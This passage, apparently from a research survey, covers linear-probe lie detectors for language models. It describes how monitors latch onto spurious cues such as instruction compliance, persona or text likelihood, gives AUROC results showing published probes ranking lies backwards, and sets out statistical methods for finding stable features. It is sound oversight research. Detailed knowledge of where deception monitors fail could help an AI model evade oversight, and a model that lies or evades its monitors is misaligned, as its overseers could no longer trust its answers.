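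Personas have a similar effect. Mahadik and Skapars had small Llama models answer questions as, for example, a spin doctor or a whistleblower, and used the resulting activations to find directions that separate deceptive from honest characters. Probes restricted to the main persona directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets. However, every character is either a deceptive or an honest type, so the role predicts the behaviour. A direction found this way could represent playing a deceptive character and have little to do with whether a particular sentence is false.

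On-policy text is text that a model wrote itself, given the same prompt, and off-policy text is text that someone inserted. A monitor has to catch on-policy lies. But a model seldom gives both a true and a false answer to the same question under the same prompt, so the labels in on-policy data tend to correlate with the prompt. Off-policy text removes this correlation, but it is text the model would hardly ever produce. The worst arrangement is to make all the lies off-policy and all the honest answers on-policy, because a probe can then succeed by detecting which text was inserted.

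Comparing versions of a model is of limited use for finding spurious features, because phrasing that predicts the label in a set of texts will do so whichever model reads them. Such comparisons are better suited to checking whether a monitor still works after an update. A developer could instead train a model to misbehave and compare it with the original, but then any other effect of the training would also distinguish the two classes. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested a direction built from this kind of comparison in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, to see whether it predicted harmful actions or only reflected the contrast used to construct it. They report negative results for this direction and for two other methods of predicting misbehaviour before it happens.

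### A worked case: lies told in character

Von Klinski and colleagues probably give the fullest example of this kind of design for lie detectors. They wrote prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five are real types of people, such as astrologers, five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. An automated pipeline proposed yes-or-no questions that each persona should get wrong, and 1,486 remained after human review and balancing. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses.

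A probe tested on these responses could get a perfect score by recognizing the prompt, because all the honest answers follow the assistant prompt and all the false ones follow a persona prompt. The honest answer was also the more likely of the two in 83.1% of pairs, so a probe could do well by tracking how likely the text was.

The shared-persona prefill removes the first cue. Prefilling means inserting text as though the model had written it. Von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same persona prompt, which instructs the model to be a staunch conspiracy theorist. One copy then states that the Moon landing was real, and the other states that it was filmed in Hollywood. Because both copies share the prompt, it no longer predicts the label. Two other cues now favor the false answer, which is more likely after this prompt and follows the instruction to play the character.

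Three smaller datasets try to isolate the possible confounding concepts:

- Likelihood. The model sees a long quiz in which false answers earn points and most of the earlier answers were false. By the final question, it considered the false answer more likely in all 100 pairs.
- Persona belief. The prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
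- Instruction compliance. The prompt asks for a sum and requires the answer in square brackets, for example. The correct number appears in round brackets and a wrong number in square ones.

Truth is anti-correlated with the named concept in each dataset. A probe that tracks truth should have an AUROC near 1, and one that tracks the named concept should have an AUROC near 0.

The eight published probes are named after the researchers who developed them, and one appears in two variants. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B, where a higher value always means the probe ranks true answers above false ones more often.

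| Probe | What its training data contrast | On-policy | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements as chat answers | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
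| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters who are honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou RepE | Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney DYL | Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and false answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat | Answers that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
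| MacDiarmid CP | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | True and false statements, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the published probes do reasonably well on the on-policy answers but rank answers backwards on the compliance test. The one exception, Goldowsky-Dill SD, ranks the on-policy answers backwards instead. Marks/Bürger Lie is the most striking case because it falls from 0.899 on-policy to 0.105 on compliance, even though its training data contains no instructions to lie. Unfamiliar content probably doesn't explain the drop, since the probe makes no mistakes on the likelihood test, which is also about numbers. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to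 be honest leads them to represent a false statement as a kind of disobedience. It's also possible that the probe responds to errors in general, and responds more strongly to the wrong brackets than to the wrong sum. In either case, the score shows that something other than truth dominates the ranking, though the probe may still carry some information about truth.

The confounding concept that a probe picks up also depends on the model. Probes trained on Cundy DolusChat have an AUROC on compliance of 0.032 for Llama, 0.989 for Gemma 3 and 0.355 for Gemma 4. Probes trained on Marks/Bürger Lie have an AUROC on persona belief of 0.791, 0.000 and 1.000 for the same three models. A developer can't assume that a training set that worked for one model will produce a good monitor for another.

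A further control shows that the probes don't fail simply because the text is inserted. Von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, so that one answer in each pair was still off-policy. Seven of the nine published variants scored higher than they had with the shared persona, and Cooney DYL rose from 0.328 to 0.991. The researchers don't consider these scores a good measure of reliability, because all the confounding concepts now favour the true answer. But the two prefilled datasets make an unusually clean pair of environments, because they contain the same questions and answers and differ only in the prompt. A probe that tracked truth alone would score about the same on both, as the new probe does (0.976 and 0.978).

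The new probe's training data apply the same idea. Two thirds are plain true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and the rest are forced-opposite questions. For example, the system prompt might require the answer "No" to every question, and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both "Yes" and "No" appear as answers, and the label depends only on which is correct. All three models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the obedient but false answer, so the true answer in these examples is both disobedient and unlikely.

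Adding the forced-opposite questions to the training topics of Marks/Bürger Lie, with no new topics, raised its AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance and from 0.885 to 0.975 with the shared persona. The shared-persona result is more persuasive, because the compliance test reverses the link that the extra data were designed to break. With the shared persona on Gemma 3, the probe's AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard was still only 0.693. All the conversations are also a single turn long, whereas models often drift into harmful personas over many turns.

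### A probe that passed every test

On Gemma 4, Cooney DYL had an AUROC of 1.000 on the on-policy answers. It also had 1.000 on the likelihood and persona belief tests and 0.990 on the compliance test, but 0.171 with the shared persona. Anyone relying on those three tests would have deployed a monitor that usually gets these role-play answers backwards.

Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other confounding concepts remain to be found. One may come from the probe's design. After each answer, the model is asked "Did you lie?", and the probe reads the activations at the reply. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist has apparently just said that the Moon landing was real, it may answer the question as the theorist would and treat the statement as a lie. The Nora test could easily miss this, since its character has one odd belief about one sum and the prompt states openly that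 the reply may contradict it.

Another explanation needs no new concept. Each test is designed to turn one concept against the truth, whereas the shared persona turns several at once. Suppose a probe's score is

score = truth + 0.4 × likelihood + 0.4 × persona belief + 0.4 × compliance

where each term is +1 or −1, or 0 if it doesn't differ between the answers. When only one concept opposes the truth, a true answer scores 0.6 and a false one −0.6, so the probe passes. When all three do, the true answer scores −0.2 and the false one 0.2, and the ranking reverses. A dataset that set truth against two concepts at a time would help to tell the explanations apart.

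### When the confounding concept is unknown

All of these designs start with someone suspecting a particular concept. Environment inference tries to do without the suspicion by splitting the training data automatically. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced the standard version, called EIIL:

1. Train a reference classifier on the pooled data in the ordinary way and freeze it.
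2. Split the examples into two environments so that the reference classifier's scores relate to the label as differently as possible.
3. Run an invariant training method on the two environments as if they were separate datasets.

For the second step, each example i gets a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e, and the loss in that environment is

R_e(w) = (1/N) Σ_i q_i(e) · loss(w · score_i, label_i)

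With the multiplier w fixed at 1, the algorithm adjusts the probabilities to make the slope of R_e with respect to w as steep as possible. A steep slope means that larger, smaller or reversed scores would fit the examples in that environment better, so the reference classifier is not optimal for them. A simpler version groups examples with similar scores, then splits each group by label. For a confident classifier, this can put its correct answers in one environment and its mistakes in the other.

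Suppose the reference classifier is a lie monitor that relies on B. EIIL would put the cases where B agrees with the label in one environment and the cases where it disagrees in the other. B's correlation with the label would then reverse completely between the two environments, which is the strongest contrast available.

Inferring the environments can work well. In the standard demonstration, a classifier sorts coloured images of handwritten digits into two classes. Colour predicts the class well in training, but the relationship is reversed in the test data. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% at best. Creager and colleagues report a test accuracy of 13.8% for ordinary training, 65.5% for invariant risk minimization (IRM) with the original environments and 68.4% for IRM with the inferred ones. On photographs of birds, accuracy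 on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method that was given the backgrounds.

EIIL works only if the reference classifier relies on the spurious feature, so that its mistakes are the examples where that feature misleads. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise until shape predicted better than colour, ordinary training learned shape, EIIL built its environments around shape, and the final classifier failed. A probe trained on a few hundred examples with thousands of coordinates each may make no mistakes on its training data. Creager and colleagues got better results on the birds by stopping the reference model's training early, and a probe might need something similar. If A and B agree in every training conversation, no way of splitting the data will help, because there are no exceptions to find.

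Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that the difficulty is fundamental. Suppose that in the pooled data, A matches the label in 75% of cases and B in 85%, with independent errors. Two quite different pairs of equally large environments could have produced those data:

| | A matches the label | B matches the label | Invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 75% | 85% | cannot be determined |
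| First possibility | 75% in both environments | 80% and 90% | A |
| Second possibility | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments | B |

The pooled data are identical, so an algorithm that sees only those data must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one. Lin and colleagues prove that similar alternatives exist quite generally. When EIIL succeeds, it is because it assumes, roughly, that the features ordinary training relies on most are spurious. To show this, they built a version of the coloured digits in which colour was the invariant feature. EIIL's test accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training and 84.7% for IRM with the true environments.

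The examples and labels alone don't contain enough information to build suitable environments. Lin and colleagues add a recorded variable Z, such as the time or place of collection, and let an algorithm choose how to group its values. The method requires that Z add no information about the label once the invariant features are known. It also requires that, for every spurious feature, some grouping of Z's values change how that feature relates to the label. They tested the method on recognizing smiles in photographs, with gender as the spurious cue. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% when Z contained one annotated attribute, such as whether the person was young, and 67.3% when it contained seven. IRM reached 75.0% with gender known.

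Developers of monitors will often have records that could serve as Z, such as the date, language, customer's application and system prompt template. In on-policy data, an instruction to lie is a bad choice for Z because it causes lies, so it is highly informative about the label even when A is known. If every instruction has both a true and a false answer, as in the forced-opposite questions, the instruction alone no longer predicts the label and can safely define environments.

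Later methods have improved on EIIL without escaping this limit. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates between inferring environments and training the invariant classifier, so that each step can use the other's results. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much closer each example is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class, and splits the data at the median. The half with the smaller differences is harder to classify and should contain more of the examples where a shortcut misleads. Accuracy for the worst-served group averaged 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same information. But *ProME* uses validation data with the groups already labeled, so the confounding concept isn't really unknown.

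*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) needs no such annotations, and its setting is closer to that of a monitor. The method freezes a trained network and collects examples of different classes that the network assigns to the same class. It then searches for a few directions in the network's internal representation that are enough to produce that shared prediction, and retrains only the last layer to stop using them. For a lie monitor, this would mean looking for what falsely flagged honest answers have in common with real lies. The method assumes that whatever the two groups share is a shortcut, and it needs data in which the monitor makes such errors. None of these methods has been shown to work on activation monitors, and their main tests used images and ordinary text classification.

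### Which concepts to suspect first

The data alone can't identify the confounding concept, so it helps to know which concepts a probe is likely to prefer. Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, tested this preference on 663 pairs drawn from 37 text features. For one pair, all the training passages were either Spanish code or English prose, and the test was whether the probe sorted Spanish prose and English code by language or by content.

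A single strength score for each feature correctly predicted the winner of 96.5% of held-out contests between probes. Strong features included the passage's language and the replacement of letters by digits, both of which affect the whole passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. The ranking for probes was nearly the same in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

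A probe's preference follows mostly from how far each feature moves the average activation. Let a be the change in activation when the first feature switches on, and b the change for the second. If the two always occur together in training, the class averages differ by a + b, and a heavily regularized probe points roughly in that direction. A passage with only the first feature lies (a − b)/2 from the midpoint, so its score is

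(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2

The score is positive if a is longer and negative if b is longer. This generalizes the earlier example in which B was three times as large as A. It also gives developers an easy way to test suspected concepts: they can measure how far each one moves the averaged activations, with the other properties balanced, and start with those that have a larger effect than the target behaviour. For a lie monitor, language, format and tone are obvious candidates.

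Making the lies more blatant is unlikely to help. When the researchers made the weaker feature more intense, for instance by making every sentence in a passage false, the winner changed in only one of the 663 probe contests. Telling the model which feature to look for also barely affected the probes.

These experiments are a limited guide to monitors. "Lying" meant that a supplied passage contained false statements, not that the model had decided to deceive someone. AI tools did most of the experimental work, and the researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, though they gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The ranking is therefore most useful for deciding what to test first.

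Adding counterexamples from one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the intended feature, was enough to get the other combination right in 69% of cases. This failed systematically when the spurious feature was much stronger, and most of those failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. A developer of a lie monitor should therefore collect both lies that follow an instruction and honest answers that disobey one.

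## Testing individual features for stability

Once the environments exist, a developer can compare how each feature behaves across them. The procedure below adapts ICP to the dictionary of units in a sparse autoencoder. The evidence for its steps comes from simulations, gene experiments and medical images, and the results may not carry over fully to monitors.

### The procedure

1. Use part of the data to reduce the dictionary to a shortlist of units that predict the label.
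2. On the remaining data, measure how often each unit on the shortlist fires on lies and on honest answers, separately in every environment.
3. Test whether these rates differ between environments.
4. Test pairs and other small sets of units in the same way, including units that failed on their own.

The data is split because some units reach the shortlist by luck, and testing them on the same examples would make them look better than they are. Steps 2 and 3 suit cases where the label causes the feature, as when a monitor processes text that already contains a lie. For features that help cause a lie, the developer should instead compare the share of lies among answers on which the unit fires.

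The shortlist is the weak point, because later steps can't recover a unit that it leaves out. In simulations with 1,000 variables and 2,000 samples, Patel found that a shortlist of ten kept about 84% of the true causes. Recovery of the true causes, where 1 is perfect, was 0.03 with a shortlist of 6 variables, 0.47 with 10 and 0.59 with 14. The shortlist of 14 required 1,470 tests, compared with 56 for the shortlist of 6, but the extra tests did less harm than leaving out true causes.

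### A worked example

This constructed example has three environments, each with 1,000 responses, half of them lies. Feature A tracks whether an answer contradicts what the model holds true, and it fires on 80% of lies and 20% of honest answers in every environment. Feature B fires when an answer disobeys an instruction. Operators tell the model to be truthful in 90% of conversations in the first environment, 80% in the second and 10% in the third, and tell it to lie in the rest.

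| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires on lies | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| A fires on honest answers | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| B fires on lies | 450 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| B fires on honest answers | 50 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Answers A classifies correctly | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Answers B classifies correctly | 90% | 80% | 10% |

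If the developer has only the first two environments and pools them, B looks better because it is right 85% of the time and A only 80%. In the third environment, B is wrong about nine answers in ten. Its firing rate on lies drops from 90% to 10%, a change large enough to see without subtle statistics.

### How many tests can hide an unstable feature

Even without the third environment, the gap between the first two should give B away. The usual test divides the difference in firing rates on lies by its standard error:

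z = (0.90 − 0.80) / √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500) ≈ 4.5

For a single planned test at the 5% level, any z above 1.96 counts as a difference, so B's 4.5 is strong evidence of one. If the developer instead skips the shortlist and tests all 16,384 units of a dictionary at that level, about 819 would fail by chance even if every unit were stable. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to about 4.7, so the test misses the change in B and B passes as stable.

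Testing a shortlist of 20 units would make B easier to catch in this case, because it lowers the threshold to about 3.0. Combining lies and honest answers in one test would also help by raising z to 6.3, although with half as many responses z would be back at 4.5. Even with these changes, the Bonferroni correction still protects against rejecting stable features. For a monitor, keeping an unstable feature is the worse mistake, and the correction makes that mistake more likely.

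Failing to find a difference is therefore not evidence of stability, because with little enough data every feature passes. In Patel's simulations with 500 samples, the test accepted an average of 25 of the 210 possible sets of four variables and 0.8 of the 10 single variables. With 2,000 samples, it accepted 4 of the sets and none of the single variables, because the larger samples allowed it to detect instability that was also present in the smaller ones.

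Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest difference between environments that the monitor could tolerate. A feature counts as stable only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points and a 90% interval, which keeps the rate of false claims of stability to 5%, the first two environments give:

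| Feature | Observed difference on lies | 90% interval | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 points | −4.2 to 4.2 | yes |
| B | 10 points | 6.3 to 13.7 | no |

Feature A passes narrowly, and only because its observed rates are exactly equal. In real samples the rates would differ slightly by chance, and a feature as stable as A would pass about a quarter of the time with 500 lies per environment. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,100 lies per environment. The feature must also pass for honest answers and for every other pair of environments. These extra requirements need no correction for multiple testing, because they can only reduce the chance of falsely calling a feature stable.

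Correcting for the number of features now makes it harder to call a feature stable. With 16,384 units, A's interval widens to ±11.4 points, and even a feature with an observed difference of zero would need about 2,600 lies per environment to pass. If a study is too small, no feature passes, whereas nearly all of them would pass with ordinary tests.

The margin has to depend on how the monitor will be used. A five-point change may be acceptable in the share of lies caught, but a five-point rise in the false positive rate, from 1% to 6%, means six times as many false alarms. The margin for honest answers therefore usually has to be much tighter than the margin for lies, which requires a lot more data.

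Some margin is unavoidable in theory too. Patel's guarantee that the procedure finds the right set assumes that every unstable set differs from a stable one by at least a fixed amount, because smaller differences can't be distinguished from noise. Even in the best case, halving that amount doubles the number of samples needed.

### Testing features together

Two features can be stable separately and unstable as a pair. Suppose units F and G each fire on 80% of lies and 20% of honest answers in both of two environments. In one environment, they fire independently of each other among lies and among honest answers. In the other, they always fire together. A monitor that raises an alarm only when both fire would behave quite differently in the two:

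| | F and G independent | F and G always together |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 64% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 20% |
| Alarms that are right, if half the answers are lies | 94% | 80% |

Testing each unit alone would reveal no problem with either. Units can also be unstable alone but stable together, as those for false denials and invented facts were, so step 4 keeps units that failed step 3. A shortlist of 20 units has 1,350 sets of up to three, which is few enough to test. Patel tested sets of up to four from a shortlist of ten, starting with the smallest and stopping at the first size where a set passed. Stopping early saves time, but it lets one falsely accepted small set determine the answer. Taking the intersection of all accepted sets, as ICP does, is less vulnerable to this error.

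The test can also be badly wrong. When an environment shifts the values of the features, a test may reject invariance even though the relationship between the features and the label hasn't changed. Patel compared several test designs on simulated data from five environments, using the true set of causes. This set is invariant by construction, so every rejection is an error, and a correct test would reject it 5% of the time. The middle columns below give the error rate on linear data and its range over three kinds of data. The last column shows how often the test detected an effect of the label that had been added to the set.

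| Test design | Error rate, linear data | Range of error rates | Added effect detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare examples with similar predictions | 0.493 | 0.240–0.500 | 0.81 |
| Also predict the environment from the features | 1.000 | 0.973–1.000 | 1.00 |
| Flexible model, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.020–0.160 | 0.86 |
| Flexible model, compare examples with similar features | 0.067 | 0.060–0.087 | 0.28 |

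Neither of the natural designs at the top works here. Comparing examples with similar predictions fails because two examples can get the same prediction from very different feature values. The generalised covariance measure needs a good estimate of how likely each environment is given the features. Strong interventions produce the environments that are most informative about stability, but they also make the environment almost certain given the features, which makes that estimate unreliable.

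Patel chose the last design, which groups examples by their features and shuffles the environment labels within each group. Its error rate is close to the intended 5%, but it misses an added effect of the label 72% of the time. These misses do little harm to Patel's search, which should reach the set of causes before any larger set. They would matter much more to a developer testing a monitor's existing set of features, because the added effect could be a feature like B.

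When the label causes the features, the developer needs to test whether the features have the same distribution in every environment among lies, and likewise among honest answers. Monitors have an advantage here because the label takes only two values, so the developer can match examples on it exactly. If the examples are independent, shuffling the environment labels within each class gives a test with the correct error rate, however far apart the environments are. If the same question appears in several environments, the developer has to shuffle its answers as a block.

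A test for features that cause the label can fail if it compares the wrong quantity across environments. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, construct a case where ICP's standard linear test accepts a non-causal feature even with unlimited data. The best slope for predicting the label from this feature is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. ICP's test fits a single line, with a slope of 0.5, to the pooled data and compares the errors around it. The errors have the same distribution in both environments, so the feature passes. Fitting a separate line in each environment reveals the difference in slopes.

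Comparing slopes alone isn't enough either. In another of their examples, the slope for an effect of the outcome is 0.5 in both environments, but the variance of the prediction error is 1 in one and 1.5 in the other. They therefore score a set S by both kinds of difference, summed over pairs of environments e and f:

I(S) = Σ w_ef [ ‖β_e − β_f‖² + ρ(ν_e − ν_f)² ]

Here β_e holds the slopes fitted in environment e, ν_e is the variance of the error, w_ef weights each pair of environments, and ρ sets the relative importance of the two terms. A score of zero means the best linear predictor and its accuracy are the same in every environment.

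### Searching larger dictionaries

Several recent methods try to avoid testing every possible set of features without first cutting the candidates to a very short list. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the search as a mixed-integer program, in which each feature has an on/off variable and a continuous slope. A solver computes the best score that any set in a large group could reach, and it discards the whole group if that score is worse than the score of a set it has already found. It can also report how far its answer could be from the best one. To control false discoveries, they look for the most stable set that excludes a given feature. If that set is clearly unstable, the feature must belong to every stable set.

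*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, the source of the earlier simulations with a third environment, gives each candidate set a probability. For a set z, the Bayesian model compares a single shared predictor g with separate predictors p_e for each environment:

P(z given the data) ∝ P(z) × Π g(label given z) / p_e(label given z)

The product runs over all examples. If the set is invariant, the shared predictor does about as well as the separate ones and the ratio stays near 1. For other sets, the ratio shrinks as data accumulate. The exact calculation covers every set, so a faster version adjusts one inclusion probability per feature instead.

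The faster version handled 6,169 yeast genes, taking about 349 seconds for each gene whose activity it predicted. It made 371 correct predictions that the researchers could verify, compared with 67 for ICP with a shortlist of ten. This is the most encouraging result for large dictionaries. But in simulations with 450 features, it needed many environments to find the exact set reliably (the simulations used up to 40), and with only two environments, it mostly returned the empty set. It also needs a limit on the size of the set (200 in the yeast study), and that limit must be below the number of examples in the smallest environment.

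| Method | Most variables tried | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian search | about 10 | The number of sets doubles with each variable |
| Faster Bayesian approximation | 6,169 | Represents competing sets poorly, and needs many environments |
| Exact mixed-integer solver | 50 | Running time rises quickly |
| Mixed-integer score, changing one feature at a time | 100 | No guarantee of finding the best set |
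| Mixed-integer tests with controlled errors | 13 | One search per feature, plus repeated resampling |

A dictionary of 16,384 units is too large for every method in the table except perhaps the Bayesian approximation. These experiments also mostly used linear models of continuous outcomes, whereas a monitor's label is usually yes or no. For now, the realistic option is probably to shortlist features and then test them with one of these methods.

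A developer also has to check how a method defines "spurious". *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) assigns each feature one of two roles. The feature either helps determine the outcome, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or responds to the outcome, with a separate coefficient in each. Features in the second role count as spurious even if those coefficients are all equal. That makes sense when looking for causes, but a monitor for harmful requests would lose its good features, since they are all effects of the label.

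### Features that reveal the environment

A less demanding approach trains a classifier to recognize the environment, without using the task label, and removes the features this classifier relies on most. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a model that analyzes microscope images of prostate tissue. The study used 8,141 tissue samples, each scanned on two machines, so the two sets of images differed in scanner but not in patients.

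The image model produces 768 numbers for each patch of tissue, which a sparse autoencoder expands into 3,840 units. Witte and colleagues averaged these units over each image and trained a linear classifier on the averages to tell the scanners apart. They zeroed the units with the largest weights towards the second scanner, then trained another linear classifier on images from the first scanner alone to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. Zeroing the units changed this classifier's input but left the image model unchanged. The final tests included four conditions absent from training: tissue from another part of the prostate, thinner slices, thicker slices and much longer staining.

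| Input to the relapse classifier | AUROC, the two scanners | AUROC, four unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original 768 numbers | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 units | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 scanner units removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 scanner units removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The improvement on unseen conditions is small, and it appeared only after most of the dictionary had been removed. Removing 1,024 units made the result worse than removing none, at 0.602. Removing 3,500 was the best of 13 options tried on those same conditions, so the gain is probably somewhat optimistic. On thin slices, the original numbers gave an AUROC of 0.605, and no version with the autoencoder did as well. Part of the benefit could simply come from using fewer features. Witte and colleagues removed random units as a control when they measured how the images cluster, but report no such control for relapse prediction.

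Many of the units that identified a scanner responded to the same tissue regions in images from both machines, so they could also carry medical information. On validation images from the first scanner, removing 3,500 units associated with the second scanner left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.714, while removing 3,500 associated with the first lowered it to 0.697.

A feature can reveal the environment without being spurious. Suppose a unit averages 3 on honest answers and 5 on lies in one environment, and 6 and 8 in another, with the same spread around each average. Its activation identifies the environment almost as well as a label would, but it also separates lies from honest answers equally well in both environments, provided the monitor uses a different threshold in each. A good feature's average activation will also differ between environments when the rate of lying does, because the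 feature fires more often where lies are more common.

A spurious feature, meanwhile, may not help identify the environment at all. In the worked example, B fires on exactly half of all answers in each of the three environments, because its rates on lies and honest answers always add up to 100%. A linear classifier trained to recognize the environment would give B no weight, so B would pass the screening even though its relationship to lying reverses completely.

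Training the environment classifier separately on lies and on honest answers fixes this. Among lies alone, B fires 90% of the time in the first environment and 10% in the third, so it stands out. A feature that fires more often only because lies are more common no longer stands out. The unit whose level shifts would still be flagged. Before removing a flagged feature, a developer should therefore check whether it ranks lies above honest answers within each environment.

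## Separating shared directions from dataset-specific ones

Testing features from a list can fail when the list contains, for example, the sum and the difference of A and B but not A itself. Other methods don't need such a list, because they divide the activation space into directions that separate lies from honest answers in every dataset and directions that do so in only some.

### Five types of truth and two kinds of lying

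Researchers disagree about whether language models have a single direction for truth across all subjects or a separate one for each subject. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both kinds, along with directions that work for some subjects but not others.

They assembled true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethical. Gemini-3-Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing dataset. They then added two kinds of lying:

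- Sycophantic lies. The model answers a multiple-choice science question, then sees it again with a note from a supposed expert who prefers a particular answer. If the model abandons its original answer for the expert's, that counts as a lie. In the honest control, the same expert prefers the model's original answer.
- Expectation-inverted lies. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. Because the user expects falsehoods, the true statements count as lies.

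The probes used Llama-3.3-70B's activations at layer 33, averaged over the response. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of data. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets performed well on each one.

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to cause part of the failure on sycophancy. Probes trained on the four non-ethical truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Two Qwen models also showed a drop, but only when the probes were more heavily regularized.

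The good transfer among the five truth types might reflect similar wording, since one model wrote most of the false statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this for an earlier set of truth probes by training a classifier on words alone and testing its transfer between the same datasets. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, this classifier was 49% accurate and the probes were 97% accurate, so wording doesn't explain that success. Wording may explain some failures, since when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the word classifier got every answer wrong and a probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was only 7% accurate.

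The expectation-inverted results need to be read differently because the label means something else in that dataset. A direction that works on both this dataset and plain facts can't be tracking truth alone. It has to rank a true statement as honest after a request for a fact and as dishonest after a request for falsehoods, which is how feature B behaves. Under the definition of lying that von Klinski and colleagues used, this dataset's labels are backwards. Probes trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five truth types, which would become 0.72 with the labels reversed. The joint probe therefore succeeds on every dataset partly by detecting disobedience, and a developer who wants a lie monitor should relabel this dataset or leave it out.

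### Measuring whether two probes agree

Researchers usually compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Ying and colleagues use the Mahalanobis cosine instead:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test dataset. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that dataset. Ordinary cosine similarity counts all dimensions equally, including thousands along which the activations barely vary. In this case the activations had 8,192 dimensions, but fewer than 100 effective ones.

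For example, suppose two probes both give weight 1 to a coordinate with variance 100. Each also gives weight 3 to its own second coordinate, which has variance 0.01 and which the other probe ignores. All three coordinates are uncorrelated. The probes' ordinary cosine is 0.1, so they look almost unrelated. Their Mahalanobis cosine is above 0.99, because the coordinates on which they differ hardly affect either probe's score.

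Ying and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the target dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes predicted the first probe's AUROC on the target with an R² of 0.98, versus 0.56 for ordinary cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later proved why the fit is so close. Let s be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the classes are equally large and the scores within each are normally distributed, then

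AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities are S-shaped functions of s, and the two curves nearly cancel. An s of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.45, while an s of 2 gives 0.92 and 0.71. Each 0.1 of cosine is therefore worth nearly 0.06 of AUROC, until both approach 1.

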